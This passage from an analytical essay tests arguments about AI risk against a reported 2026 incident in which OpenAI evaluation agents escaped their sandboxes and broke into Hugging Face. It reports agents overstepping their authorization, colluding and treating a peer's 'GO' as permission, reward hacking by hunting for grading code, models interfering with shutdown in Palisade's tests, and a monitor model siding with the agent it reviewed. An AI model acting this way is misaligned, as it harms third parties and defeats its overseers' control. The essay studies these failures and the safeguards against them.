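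The incident also counts against the drives version. About two-thirds of the sampled agents wanted infrastructure or credentials, and acquiring resources is one of Bostrom's intermediate goals. Omohundro would say that the agents sought credentials because they were useful, but training may also have rewarded similar behavior directly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the research model. During that run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and training then reinforced the behavior. OpenAI compares such cheating to the boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race.

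On either explanation, the agents developed an unwanted tendency that nobody programmed. But if they had only learned a habit, the incident would be weaker evidence for Omohundro's general claim.

The evidence about self-preservation is more mixed. Many agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help others. Other agents urged one agent with a large remaining budget to give up its run. That agent wrote that its own prospects might already be close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." A different agent abandoned a similar experiment because the risk to its own task was too high. Some of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances. Still, these agents weren't trying to survive at all costs, and some weren't even protecting their chance of completing the task OpenAI had given them.

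Bales and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which Gallow found a plausible case for some of Bostrom's intermediate goals but not for others, so the goals may need separate evidence.

In 2025 Palisade Research tested self-preservation directly by giving language models simple math problems and warning them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even when instructed to allow it, and far more often without that instruction. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the instructions were ambiguous because they also required the model to finish the problems. When the two researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. Palisade later reported that several newer models sometimes interfered even when explicitly instructed not to.

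The DeepMind criticism weakens the claim that the models valued their own survival. It is less of a problem for Omohundro, since a model that avoids shutdown to finish its math problems behaves like Russell's coffee robot. LeCun could also cite the DeepMind result, because a simple instruction fixed the behavior in those tests.

This evidence supports the design version more than the harm and drives versions. The agents at OpenAI had a set of written instructions, a history of rewards in training, and whatever tendencies that training had left. Those tendencies led to the attack, which the instructions prohibited. Agents also picked up new aims from one another. One agent noted that its original task was an exploit challenge and that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Nobody could have predicted this behavior by looking for a final goal in the code.

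That supports the complaint about programmed goals, but it isn't reassuring. In the 2019 debate, LeCun said AI would be easier to control than humans because people could "directly modify" its objective. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable. If a system's tendencies come from training, engineers may have no single line of code to change, and they have to find out what further training will do.

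The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents like this one, investigate the most serious, and determine which "motives" drove the behavior and how training produced them. METR's work at OpenAI didn't cover training, and its investigators couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had locked it away.

A controlled experiment would help more than another incident. A developer could train two copies of a model, removing from one copy's training every case where seeking extra access earned a reward. If that copy still sought access whenever it was useful for a new task, that would support Omohundro's explanation. If only the other copy did so, the tendency would look like a habit that better training could prevent.

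### Safeguards on the test track

LeCun often compares AI safety to car safety. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a half-joking post in which LeCun says that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes." LeCun compares it to building a 1,000-horsepower car with no brakes and no way to turn it off. In the 2019 debate, he asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

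OpenAI's public products come with standing instructions, classifiers that look for unsafe activity, and automatic reviewers. OpenAI left these safeguards out of its internal hacking evaluation, which was meant to measure what the models were capable of. It later built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during such evaluations, and found that its standard ChatGPT setup could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* likewise claims that the safeguards on its products would have detected the incident.

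These results support LeCun's view that engineers can build useful safeguards. But OpenAI was judging its own safeguards in hindsight, on behavior it already knew about. A hundredfold reduction may also leave many failures. If one agent in ten misbehaved without the safeguards, one in a thousand would still misbehave with them, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations.

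One obvious safeguard was in place and failed. The agents worked inside isolated virtual computers that OpenAI had tested, and they got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about. This failure is harder for LeCun to explain than the missing safeguards, because it didn't depend on anyone carelessly leaving a safeguard out.

OpenAI also had several chances to notice the problem:

- **May 12:** An agent left the first known message for other agents.
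- **May 26:** An agent gained unauthorized internet access. An internal team observed some of this activity late in the month.
- **July 4:** The agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.
- **July 10–13:** Agents obtained Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems.
- **July 19:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate the agents' activity.

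Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI do what people intend) as of security. The failures were mostly ordinary ones that a company with competent engineers could make. For example, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realize the significance of what another team had seen in May.

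The test itself contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Most had already obtained the correct secret string by cheating, but they had read an online description of the test and thought the scoring program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Designers have trouble foreseeing this kind of behavior, which is why Bales and colleagues doubted Pinker's version of the objection.

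Other developers besides OpenAI have had this problem. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other cases of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies. These cases make it hard to argue that competent developers always add working safeguards. They don't show how often the safeguards fail, because nobody has published how many evaluations ran without incident.

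LeCun had also proposed building a second machine to stop a dangerous one, and said the second would "win every time" because specialized machines beat general ones. The incident offers mixed evidence. OpenAI's automatic reviewer flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions when the company ran it later. But METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the agents' records and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled its investigators. Reading old records takes some of the same judgment as stopping an attack in progress, though the tasks differ.

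OpenAI has since tightened its rules to require chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This fits LeCun's expectation that AI will become safe through repeated correction, as cars and jetliners did. He acknowledged in the debate that some early jetliners lost their wings. The comparison is reassuring only if people can still make corrections after a superintelligence's first serious failure.

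Failure rates would be better evidence about the engineer version. Companies could report how many agents they ran, how many got past a safeguard, and how long people took to notice. Outside testers could try to defeat the safeguards before a company relies on them. A failure rate that stayed low as models became more capable would support LeCun, and a rising one would support Russell.

### Understanding and obeying

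The agents at OpenAI seem to have understood that they weren't supposed to attack Hugging Face. According to METR, they discussed the limits of their instructions at length. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server." METR searched small samples of transcripts and found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of the task. Yet of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined it. One acknowledged going beyond the intended task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

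This is direct evidence against the premise the meaning version depends on, that a system able to understand an instruction's purpose will also act on it. Until now, the usual evidence that a system could understand the purpose without acting on it came from people, such as swindlers, or from thought experiments about paperclips.

Understanding did have some influence. OpenAI quotes agents that refused to take part, one of which called the attack "clearly unethical." Another agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and it obeyed when one of them vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access. But almost none of the agents considered alerting a human. METR's search of all its transcripts found between three and six that did, and none of them followed through.

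Some agents also treated another agent's approval as permission. One wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, writing that authorization had arrived. It understood that it needed permission but accepted it from an agent that had no authority to give it. That is partly a failure of judgment, so someone who holds the meaning version could say that a more intelligent machine wouldn't make the same mistake.

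The same reply also partly applies to the whole incident, because these agents weren't superintelligent. They worked badly together at times, and they spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. If understanding leads to obedience only above some higher level of intelligence, the incident couldn't reveal this. The meaning version would then be difficult to test before somebody builds the machine it is supposed to make safe.

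The incident also doesn't test Loosemore's argument, which is about a machine that goes ahead while its makers protest. Nobody protested to these agents, because the people responsible didn't know what the agents were doing.

Alexander Kruel's argument that developers will discard systems that don't do what people mean has some support. Most of the agents came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, and the company's standard product setup made attempts to compromise infrastructure much rarer. But about 5 percent of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already passed the company's tests for release. OpenAI had switched off some of its protections for the evaluation. This suggests customers were relying on the protections around the model as well as on its willingness to follow instructions.

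Researchers could test the meaning version more directly by giving models of increasing ability the same impossible task, explaining what the task is for, and having a person object when a model starts to cheat. They would need to train the models the same way, so that any difference came from ability. If the more capable models stopped more reliably, that would be the first good evidence for the meaning version. If they understood the objection better but ignored it just as often, defenders of the meaning version would need a different reason to expect a superintelligence to obey.
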